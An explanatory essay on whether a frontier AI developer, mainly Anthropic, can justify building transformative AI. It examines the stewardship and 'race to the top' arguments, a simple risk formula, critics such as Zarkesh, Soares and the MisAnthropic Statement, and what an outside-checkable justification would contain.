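# Should a leading AI developer be trusted with transformative AI? The arguments, and the outside scrutiny they would need to pass

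## What the companies claim, and why outsiders ask for proof

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy, science or the balance of power on at least the scale of the industrial revolution. The companies nearest to building it are the frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI business. The companies more often write about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses that term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, which defines them by their abilities rather than their effect on the world.

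Several of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy that says which dangers the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A typical framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer networks, and ties safeguards to each threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Under these frameworks, the company itself sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the policy.

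### One claim with three meanings

The stewardship claim holds that the world is better off if a particular developer, rather than the available alternatives, builds and controls transformative AI. This goes beyond a safety framework, which covers how a company builds. Anthropic makes the claim most openly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, describes the company's position as a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

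The claim can mean that the developer is safer than its rivals, or that it is safe enough whatever they do. It can also imply that the developer has the right to make decisions that affect everyone.

A company can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its closest rival's has a 10% chance. The company is safer than its rival, but 5% is still far more risk than people accept when they board an aircraft. Even a developer that had brought the danger close to zero would need some reason why its executives should have the authority to decide how such a technology enters the world, rather than a legislature or the public. In its sentence about the bet, Anthropic only compares itself with other developers.

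### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to develop AGI and then use it on humanity's problems, according to a profile of Legg in TIME. Legg has since led the company's technical work on AGI safety. Hardly anyone else was pursuing AGI in 2010, so the founders had no front-runner to distrust. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and together they soon became the front-runner.

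In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn partly from the court case between the two men, already contains the core of the stewardship claim, which is that AI is coming regardless and that it would be better for one builder to develop it than another. A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide", meaning Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

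OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit, and its public case was milder. Fortune (2015) reported that the founders seemed concerned about how far commercial interests guided AI research. They wrote in their launch statement (copy kept by the Future of Life Institute) that the world would need a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Musk was blunter in private, writing in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Hassabis had warned Musk in a January 2016 email, published by Internal Tech Emails, that OpenAI's enthusiasm for open-source AI might increase the risk to the world.

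By 2017 OpenAI's founders also distrusted one another. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason could not accept a structure in which Musk might become the dictator. In the same message they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. OpenAI (2024) released this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while fighting Musk in court, so it may have chosen messages that helped its case. Musk resigned as co-chair in 2018 and in 2023 started a competitor, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

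Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, and Fortune (2026) wrote in September that the company has pitched itself ever since as the more responsible of the leading developers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that serious safety research needs the largest models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Such research therefore needs an institution that can "both work with large models and prioritize safety". The document names no rival, but the founders had left a company that already worked with large models, so it clearly implies that OpenAI did not prioritize safety enough.

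These comparisons cannot all be correct, since at most one developer can be the safest. Not every developer needs the argument. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called the fear that AI is a huge danger "farfetched", and a company that sees little danger in AI has little reason to present itself as humanity's protection against it.

### Why a company's own word is weak evidence

A frontier developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do, and it chooses what to disclose. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish its research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. That is a respectable reason, but the policy also leaves outsiders unable to check how capable the next model is or how much the company itself has advanced the field.

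OpenAI's early emails contain a small example of its founders' private reasons differing from their public ones. While the founders were praising open-source AI in interviews, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that until then sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. Two months later, in a draft answer for *Wired* magazine, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI might one day hold back a dangerous technology, but he did not mention recruitment.

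Money is another reason for outsiders to ask for proof. *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026) reports that private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in 2026, and that the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, at a value that press reports put at $1.5 trillion or possibly $2 trillion. On its share-offering page, Anthropic gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. A financial interest of that size can bias people's judgement without making them lie. Brockman and Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, admitted in their 2017 message, when OpenAI was a non-profit with about 55 staff, that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed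 the question of who would control AGI.

Money also affects how a company describes the danger, and critics disagree about the direction. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports a long-standing accusation of "doom marketing", meaning that Anthropic advertises its products by calling them frightening. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues the opposite about the share filing, where he thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal company to investors. Either criticism could be right, or both could be, for different audiences, and someone who has only the company's statements cannot tell.

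Even a candid company would be a poor judge of how much risk to take. Its owners and staff collect much of the gain if things go well, while most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Altman has written that OpenAI will operate as if the risks of AGI are existential. If they are, a company weighing them against its own prospects will tend to accept more risk than the public would.

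### The request for a written justification

The first prominent request was for a plan. In 2022 Rob Bensinger wrote up a challenge on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. They praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), although they disagreed with its approach of using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. They asked Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, with sensitive parts blurred if necessary. They argued that writing a plan would make an organisation put its crucial assumptions in one place, where others could spot inconsistencies and the organisation would have to notice when new facts undermined them. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had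 a plan. A commenter objected that nobody had run the draft past the companies first, and Bensinger replied that a norm of asking permission would silence more criticism than it improved.

Within months both OpenAI and Anthropic had published long statements, though neither presented theirs as a reply to the challenge. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that the upside of AGI is so great that it is not "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Anthropic's bet rests on AI coming regardless, whereas Altman's argument rests partly on wanting it to come. He rejected stopping forever but did not address the more modest option of a delay. On paper, he offered outsiders a good deal: independent audits before new releases, perhaps independent review before training, "great scrutiny" of every attempt to build AGI, and public consultation on major decisions.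 He also pointed to a promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist other organisations on safety instead of racing them late in development. He was vaguer about when OpenAI would change course. He said the company would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, but he named no observation that would show the shift.

Anthropic's *Core views* came two weeks later, in March 2023. It set out three scenarios, in which making AI safe turns out to be easy, hard but solvable, or essentially impossible. If it proved essentially impossible, Anthropic promised to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. The company conceded that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, and that its view of AI progress might be biased because it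 develops AI. It also promised to make commitments, which outsiders could read and check, to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if they met safety standards. These commitments became the RSP. Anthropic also promised to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

Neither statement satisfied the sceptics. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil issuing a superb statement on climate change, with a promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The company would give up nothing when it made the promise. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found Anthropic's document unpersuasive for two reasons. It did not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and staff, who would all face heavy pressure to accelerate, and it did not explain why other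 developers would pay attention to the company's safety work. Anthropic had written only that its safety concerns shaped its corporate governance and hiring, which does little to answer these objections.

A sharper request followed later in 2023. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the fact that three big developers called misaligned AI a potential threat to human existence and went on building. The post lists reasons that could make this defensible:

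- a less careful developer would otherwise get there first
- several competing AGI projects at once would be dangerous
- another country, China in particular, might win
- safety research needs large models, which are coming anyway

A developer relying on such a reason should tell the public and policymakers so, admit that what it is doing is not safe, and name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would lead it to consider stopping. This asks for more than a plan, because events could then refute the justification. A reviewer who later returned to the post did not think a responsible developer should pause alone, but still judged that no developer had given a full account of its situation and that *Core views* did not count as one.

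The companies' later publications meet the request in part. In a February 2025 essay, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025), Altman floated a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth. That concerns who should benefit from AGI and does little to explain why OpenAI should build it. Anthropic has come closer. Its 2026 constitution gives the reason for building and makes it conditional. In June 2026 the company said it would back a pause if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders could observe such an agreement, but Anthropic cannot produce one alone, so the condition requires nothing of it until its rivals act. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately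 slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic filed to sell shares that October, Mowshowitz read the filing as a refusal to slow down alone, although the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on outside control in June 2026. He wrote that transparency laws of the kind Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois were no longer enough, and called for binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft and drugs. A drug manufacturer generally has to satisfy a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it, which is a much heavier burden of proof than Yudkowsky and Soares had asked of the companies.

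## The argument that the most careful company should stay at the frontier

Anthropic's bet on keeping careful developers at the frontier needs more support than the bare assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless. The company's leaders have supplied most of it in their essays and public replies to critics, and it comes to five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever this company does.
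2. How much care the builder takes changes how dangerous the result is.
3. This company takes more care than the rivals that would otherwise be in its place.
4. Being at the frontier gives the company influence over its rivals and over the law.
5. By taking part, the company does not add more risk than it removes.

According to this argument, a company can lower the risk in two ways. It can carefully build the first powerful system itself, or it can make its rivals more careful, so that it matters less who builds it first. People on both sides often treat the two as one, although the evidence for them is quite different.

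### Whether someone will build it anyway

In *Import AI 458*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that slowing AI down to give humanity more time would likely be a good thing if anyone could do it elegantly. But without a coordinated global slowdown, he sees developers in many countries competing at breakneck speed. If he is right, one company's withdrawal would change little. Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

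Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. He and Clark are partly talking about different things. Anthropic cannot stop AI development by leaving, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese developers would carry on, but governments have much more power over the outcome. A company can therefore reasonably cite inevitability when explaining its own choices, though it is a poor argument to make to a legislature. Mowshowitz made roughly this complaint in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an earlier Amodei essay, which he read as ruling out much effort because others would go ahead regardless.

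Critics usually find the China argument the hardest to answer. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

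Amodei's proposals in the same essay partly answer Karpf. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree, with government help, to limit the rate of progress, and he wants those governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The first premise then becomes the weaker claim that someone will build powerful AI, but the date can change. This creates a problem for the fifth premise, because a company that can help delay powerful AI may already have helped speed it up.

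### Whether care helps, and whether this company takes more of it

Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that some people pictured building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the builders can change the odds. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the company trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that carefully built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that someone else built carelessly.

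This is hard to dispute for today's models, but less certain for later ones. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within the range of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond that range. Some of the company's own researchers are unsure which is the case. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, said that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He considered present models low risk but worried about future AI that repeatedly improves itself. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, a careful developer has nearly the same odds of doing so as a careless one.

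Amodei replies that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on the company recognising in time that safe AI is not possible, which Anthropic admitted in 2023 might be difficult.

The third premise is a comparison, and even some of Anthropic's critics grant it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long attack posted on the LessWrong forum, lists in the strategy's favour that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's, at least in the ordinary ways that researchers can already observe. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning that summer, believes that the company selects for altruistic staff and leaders. Zarkesh also credits it with delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number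 of researchers from capabilities to safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October on a list Amodei had published of other commercially costly choices.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, Fortune reported. One company could still be more careful than the other, but his account suggests that the difference may be small.

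Zarkesh argues that Anthropic is badly placed to judge how much more careful it is than its rivals. Much of its reason for pushing ahead is that it does not trust anyone else to lead. The better its staff think of OpenAI or Google, the harder it is for them to justify their own work, so they have an incentive to think badly of their rivals. Zarkesh saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns and found this uncomfortable for that reason. This does not show that Anthropic is wrong about its rivals, but it is a reason to give the company's own estimate of the difference very little weight.

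### What the numbers would have to be

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. Let s be the chance that the careful company builds the first powerful system, r_c the risk of catastrophe if it does, and r_o the risk if a rival gets there first. Then:

total risk = s·r_c + (1 − s)·r_o

Suppose s is 0.4, r_c is 15% and r_o is 30%. The total risk is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30%, or 24%. If the company stays out, a rival will certainly build first and the risk is 30%, so taking part lowers the risk by six percentage points. These inputs are illustrative. The 15% and 30% come from a hypothetical in a forum debate about what an Anthropic employee might believe, and nobody has measured either figure.

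The reduction in risk equals s × (r_o − r_c), so it shrinks quickly if the company overrates its own safety. If r_c were actually 25%, the company would still be the safest builder available, but its participation would lower the risk by only two percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the first company to build transformative AI determines the outcome. Participants in the same debate objected that the other companies would keep building after Anthropic succeeded. If each developer's system carries its own independent risk, a rival alone creates a 30% risk, while a rival and a careful company together create a risk of 1 − (0.70 × 0.85), or 40.5%. An additional developer then increases the total risk, however careful it is. Defenders answer that the first company will have a large influence on what people use the technology for and on the rules that develop around it. Amodei's point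 about defensive AI would also support their case. The disagreement depends heavily on how much the first system constrains later ones, a question that people on both sides often leave out.

CA23 argues that Anthropic is in fact relying on coming first. On this reading, the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then let AI improve itself rapidly in the hope of taking some decisive action that makes the world safe. CA23 first objects that, judging by the current race, the lead would be less than a month, which is very little time to solve a problem that years of work have not solved.

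Amodei denies that the race to the top is an attempt to finish a safe system before a rival finishes a dangerous one. If he is right, most of the benefit has to come from the other route, which is Anthropic's effect on everyone else's r_o.

### Influence over rivals

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that a careful company at the frontier pulls its rivals towards safer practice. He describes several ways this can happen, including other developers adopting safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk helping society oversee the whole industry. He explains hiring most fully. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies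 almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This lowers r_o in the formula. If Anthropic's example reduces its rivals' risk from 30% to 25%, the total falls from 24% to 21%, and the saving rises from six percentage points to nine. Even if the company did not win and s were zero, the saving would be five points, all from lower risk in its rivals' systems.

So the company's place in the race matters less on this route, although Amodei thinks it still matters. He writes that the leading company can pull others up with more force, while a company further back can do it to some extent. Anthropic was less measured after the White House published an accord on superintelligence in the autumn of 2026, when it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, that remark would justify almost any speed. Mowshowitz recounts that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin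 included it in a list of grievances, and that Amodei conceded it could have been handled better.

The safety frameworks are the most visible sign that rivals have copied Anthropic. Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Philipp Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, notes that the three share structural features. CA23, a critic of the strategy, thinks some competitors probably have better safety practices than they would have had without Anthropic. Zarkesh credits the company with setting important precedents for safety and transparency.

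Dubach suggests instead that the companies may have developed similar frameworks in parallel because they were under similar regulatory pressure. The British government did ask leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit. The order of publication is consistent with both explanations.

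The same difficulty is now arising with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to them and called on governments to require them of its competitors. According to Amodei, the White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reports that six companies had signed the accord by mid-October. If Google or Meta lets evaluators in next year, either Anthropic's example or the government's request could explain it. The two may not be separate causes, since a company that persuades a government to press its rivals has influenced them too.

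Dubach proposes a test that compares how quickly frontier abilities spread between developers with how quickly safety practices do. He judges that the evidence up to May 2026 leans towards abilities spreading faster, which would make the race to the top a story Anthropic tells about itself. The comparison is useful, but it cannot show whether Anthropic made a difference, because safety practices could spread slowly and still spread faster than they would have without it. Amodei's hiring story is closer to the right kind of evidence, because it describes a mechanism that a rival's recruiters could confirm or deny. But he names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether a candidate's remark led to a change of policy.

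If a careful company's good example raises other developers' standards, weakening its own commitments presumably gives them an excuse to do the same. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, reasoning that a company that paused alone would fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives everyone a reason to loosen further.

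Rivals also sometimes make the first concession. Zarkesh points to OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and are among the most closely guarded figures at any frontier developer. OpenAI published them with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and they could help developers agree on how fast to go. Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may also expect comparisons on this measure to favour it.

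The better the race to the top works, the closer r_o comes to r_c, and the less anyone gains from having Anthropic build the first system. If it worked completely, the company's only safety reason to be ahead would be to stop its rivals from slipping back.

### Influence over the law

The fourth premise also covers legislation. CA23 lists commercial success among the strategy's advantages because it is extremely useful for influencing policy. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He says supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous at the time. If that is right, the company has lowered r_o for every developer in the state.

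Whether the influence does good depends on what the company asks for. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Calvin complained that it would override significant parts of state law and, despite some good provisions, seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a dangerous system. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language. He said it left out things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. This did not persuade Mowshowitz (2026), who in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* took the bill as a sign of the compromise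 Anthropic would accept and thought the terms were bad. Amodei later said the draft was among the matters that could have been handled better.

SB 53 and the draft bill show that Anthropic can get legislators to listen, but they don't show that a company whose success depends on the rules will reliably ask for the rules the public needs.

### Whether taking part adds more risk than it removes

The fifth premise is the one Amodei himself treats as difficult. Being ahead helps a company pull others up, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling it, but believes the record vindicates the strategy overall.

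Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated AI development in three ways. It pushed the frontier forward itself. It helped Chinese developers through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. And it pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's hostile view of its competitors and of China has held back the cooperation that would make a slowdown possible.

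In the worked example, a fairly small increase in risk would cancel the benefit of Anthropic's participation. If participation raises every risk by a quarter, the total goes from 24% back to 30%. The same thing happens if competition makes only the rivals more careless, so that r_o rises from 30% to 40%. If the race to the top succeeds, the total starts at 21%, and all the risks would have to rise by about 43% to cancel the benefit.

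Nobody has good estimates of these effects. One defence is that OpenAI and Google were competing hard before Anthropic had a product, so an additional competitor may have changed their plans only a little. Another is Amodei's argument that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On that view, safety researchers could not have made good use of any time the world lost because of Anthropic in its early years.

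The timing argument is weaker than it looks. Losing a year in 2023 brings the dangerous period forward by a year, and legislatures and evaluators needed that year even if alignment researchers did not. The argument also doesn't justify accelerating now, when Amodei says that models are an almost endless source of insight and that extra time would be valuable.

Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable. Each step made sense to people who trusted Anthropic more than its rivals, but Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how much it took for the company to accept any decision that might leave it behind. Calvin's list includes $500 billion in computing deals and the figure that Claude now "leads"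 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. But a frontier developer accelerates the field through its ordinary business, so Amodei concedes much of what a critic of the fifth premise would want.

Dubach argues that the two parts of the strategy conflict. Anthropic needs commercial success to be worth copying, but rivals have less incentive to copy it once it competes with them for the same contracts.

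### The MisAnthropic Statement

These objections reached a much wider public in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet is racing to build it first. They also accuse the company of using safety branding to court investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

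The signatories are an unusual mix. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Steven Pinker signed, as did the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the signatories agree on very little, but that they all see a threat in a company persuading itself that its "own dominance is the greater good".

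Having such varied signatories gives the statement political force but limits what anyone can infer from it. Verdon and Nate Soares both signed, but they cannot both want Anthropic to slow down. The statement includes no call for the company to stop or do anything else in particular. Some signatories also run or fund businesses with a stake in who leads the industry. The signatories share a distrust of Anthropic's claim to special standing.

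The first charge is logically incomplete. Someone who sincerely believed all five premises would warn that the technology is dangerous and build it anyway, exactly as the signatories describe. To show that this is wrong, a critic has to refute one of the premises. The other charges do more to challenge them. In announcing the statement, the Center said that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which bears on whether it is more careful, and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills, which bears on whether its influence does any good. The Center also said that Anthropic was pitching recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. This charge is the most damaging because it concerns the very thing Anthropic says needs restraint.

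Amodei had answered some of this before the statement appeared. In October he defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic's sacrifices far outweighed the failings on Calvin's list. His November essay goes further on self-improvement. It proposes a law that would require developers to assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development as a whole and limit how fast AI may improve itself, so that the process never becomes fully recursive. The essay also describes Anthropic's first voluntary steps towards following such rules. The law would bind Anthropic too, and would cost it money if investors really are paying for self-improving AI.

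A defender might add that singling out Anthropic, the company that talks most openly about the danger, gives its rivals a reason to keep quiet. The signatories say they singled it out because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and profits from that reputation. Both points seem fair.

### Soares and the duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, who had asked Anthropic for a written plan in 2022, published his own criticism, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the day after the statement. He does not know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that whoever takes on the job also takes on a greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

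This objection holds even if all five premises are true. The formula compares only staying in the race with leaving it, but a company that stays can also use its money and standing to try to end the race. If it doesn't, it is partly responsible for the inevitability it uses to justify staying. Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders fail here because they will not speak plainly. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei, by Soares's account, changed the subject, insisting that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that interpretation almost immediately.

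Anthropic's defenders can point to the legislative proposals, the offer to join a multilateral pause and the call for coordination with China. These are attempts to change the circumstances, and no other frontier developer's chief executive has publicly backed a plan quite like Amodei's. But Soares asked the company to do everything in its power, and as of September Anthropic was still circulating weaker terms than its chief executive advocates. Zarkesh suspects that the real test will come when Anthropic has to support a particular pacing mechanism that would make it give up its competitive position. There will be reasonable arguments against any such mechanism, and even the people making them may not know whether they are objecting on the merits.

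### Whether a frontier company should shut down

Some critics want a frontier company to close and announce that it does not know how to make its product safe. They think governments that had treated the danger as speculative could not ignore a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars shutting itself down over it. The critics also think the closure would take away an excuse from companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did, though they do not expect it to stop other companies by itself. In a milder version of the proposal, the company keeps its staff but stops training stronger models, and spends its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money runs out.

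The formula can show how much the company's exit would have to raise the chance of a coordinated pause to justify leaving. Suppose that a pause would carry a 5% risk and has no chance of happening while the company stays in the race. If the company's exit leads to a pause with probability p, the total risk becomes (30 − 25p)%. This equals the original example's 24% when p is 0.24, so the company should leave if its exit would raise the chance of a pause by more than 24 percentage points. If a pause already has a one-in-five chance with the company in the race, the threshold drops to about 19 points, because staying then reduces the total risk by less.

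Twenty-four points is a lot to expect from one announcement. A sceptic in the forum debate doubted that leaving would noticeably affect the other developers. Others thought the public would assume that the company had closed because it was losing money and was making excuses, unless it was OpenAI or Anthropic, which ordinary people have heard of. The company would also give up whatever influence it has over rivals and legislators, and perhaps its access to the largest models for safety research. Proponents reply that plenty of research can use existing models and that other developers could grant access to newer ones. No frontier developer has tried anything like this, so both sides are guessing. One participant guessed that powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later, which would be a large effect, but that guess assumed Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind would all stop.

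A few critics refuse to weigh the consequences at all. They think building something likely to kill everyone is wrong in the way murder is, and that preventing two other murders does not excuse committing one. Defenders answer that extreme situations suspend ordinary prohibitions. For example, many people who think nuclear weapons are terrible would still not want their own country to disarm alone. The critics have a good reply that works even if consequences matter, which is that people keep firm rules partly because they judge consequences badly when they have a stake in the answer. Zarkesh, who was already questioning Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, did not realize the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

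## What a fair comparison with the alternatives would contain

People inside a company can easily miss their own motivated reasoning, as Zarkesh did, which is a good reason for the company to write its comparison down, where people with no stake in the answer can check it. A safety case, which argues that one system is safe enough for one use, can't replace this document, because it doesn't cover what would have happened if somebody else, or nobody, had built the system. For an outsider to test the stewardship claim, the document would need to contain:

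- the alternatives, by name
- the same measures for every candidate, including the author
- probabilities, with the reasons for them
- the strongest evidence against the author
- a limit on acceptable risk, as well as a ranking
- the observations that would make the company slow down, stop or yield to someone else

### What goes wrong when something is missing

Companies tend to leave the alternatives vague. Anthropic's constitution compares safety-focused developers with developers who care less about safety, but doesn't name any of the less careful ones. The names matter because the benefit of a company continuing to develop AI depends on who would gain if it stopped. If Anthropic closed, its staff, customers and chips would probably go mostly to OpenAI and Google, and much less to the most careless developer in the field. Comparing Anthropic with that developer would therefore overstate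 how much good Anthropic does.

A company that picks its own measures can nearly always find some on which it wins. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks and Anthropic first in the five other areas they graded, so in the summer of 2026 each company could truthfully have cited a first place. A company making a fair comparison would choose the measures before looking at the results, apply them to everyone and publish the ones it loses on.

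A fair comparison would state probabilities, because two executives can agree that a catastrophe is "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other means 20%, a difference large enough to reverse the conclusion. It would also explain how each number was reached, since nobody can argue with 15% without knowing where it came from. These numbers would be guesses, but the company is already acting on some guess of this kind. It could publish a range, ask several people to estimate separately, and say what they disagreed about.

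The company also knows about failed tests, near misses and arguments that cautious staff lost, which its critics don't. If it leaves these out, readers can't tell whether its record is clean. In October 2026 Amodei and Calvin each published a list covering roughly the same year at Anthropic. Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, and Calvin listed its failings. A fair justification would contain both, and Anthropic ought to be able to describe its failings better than Calvin can.

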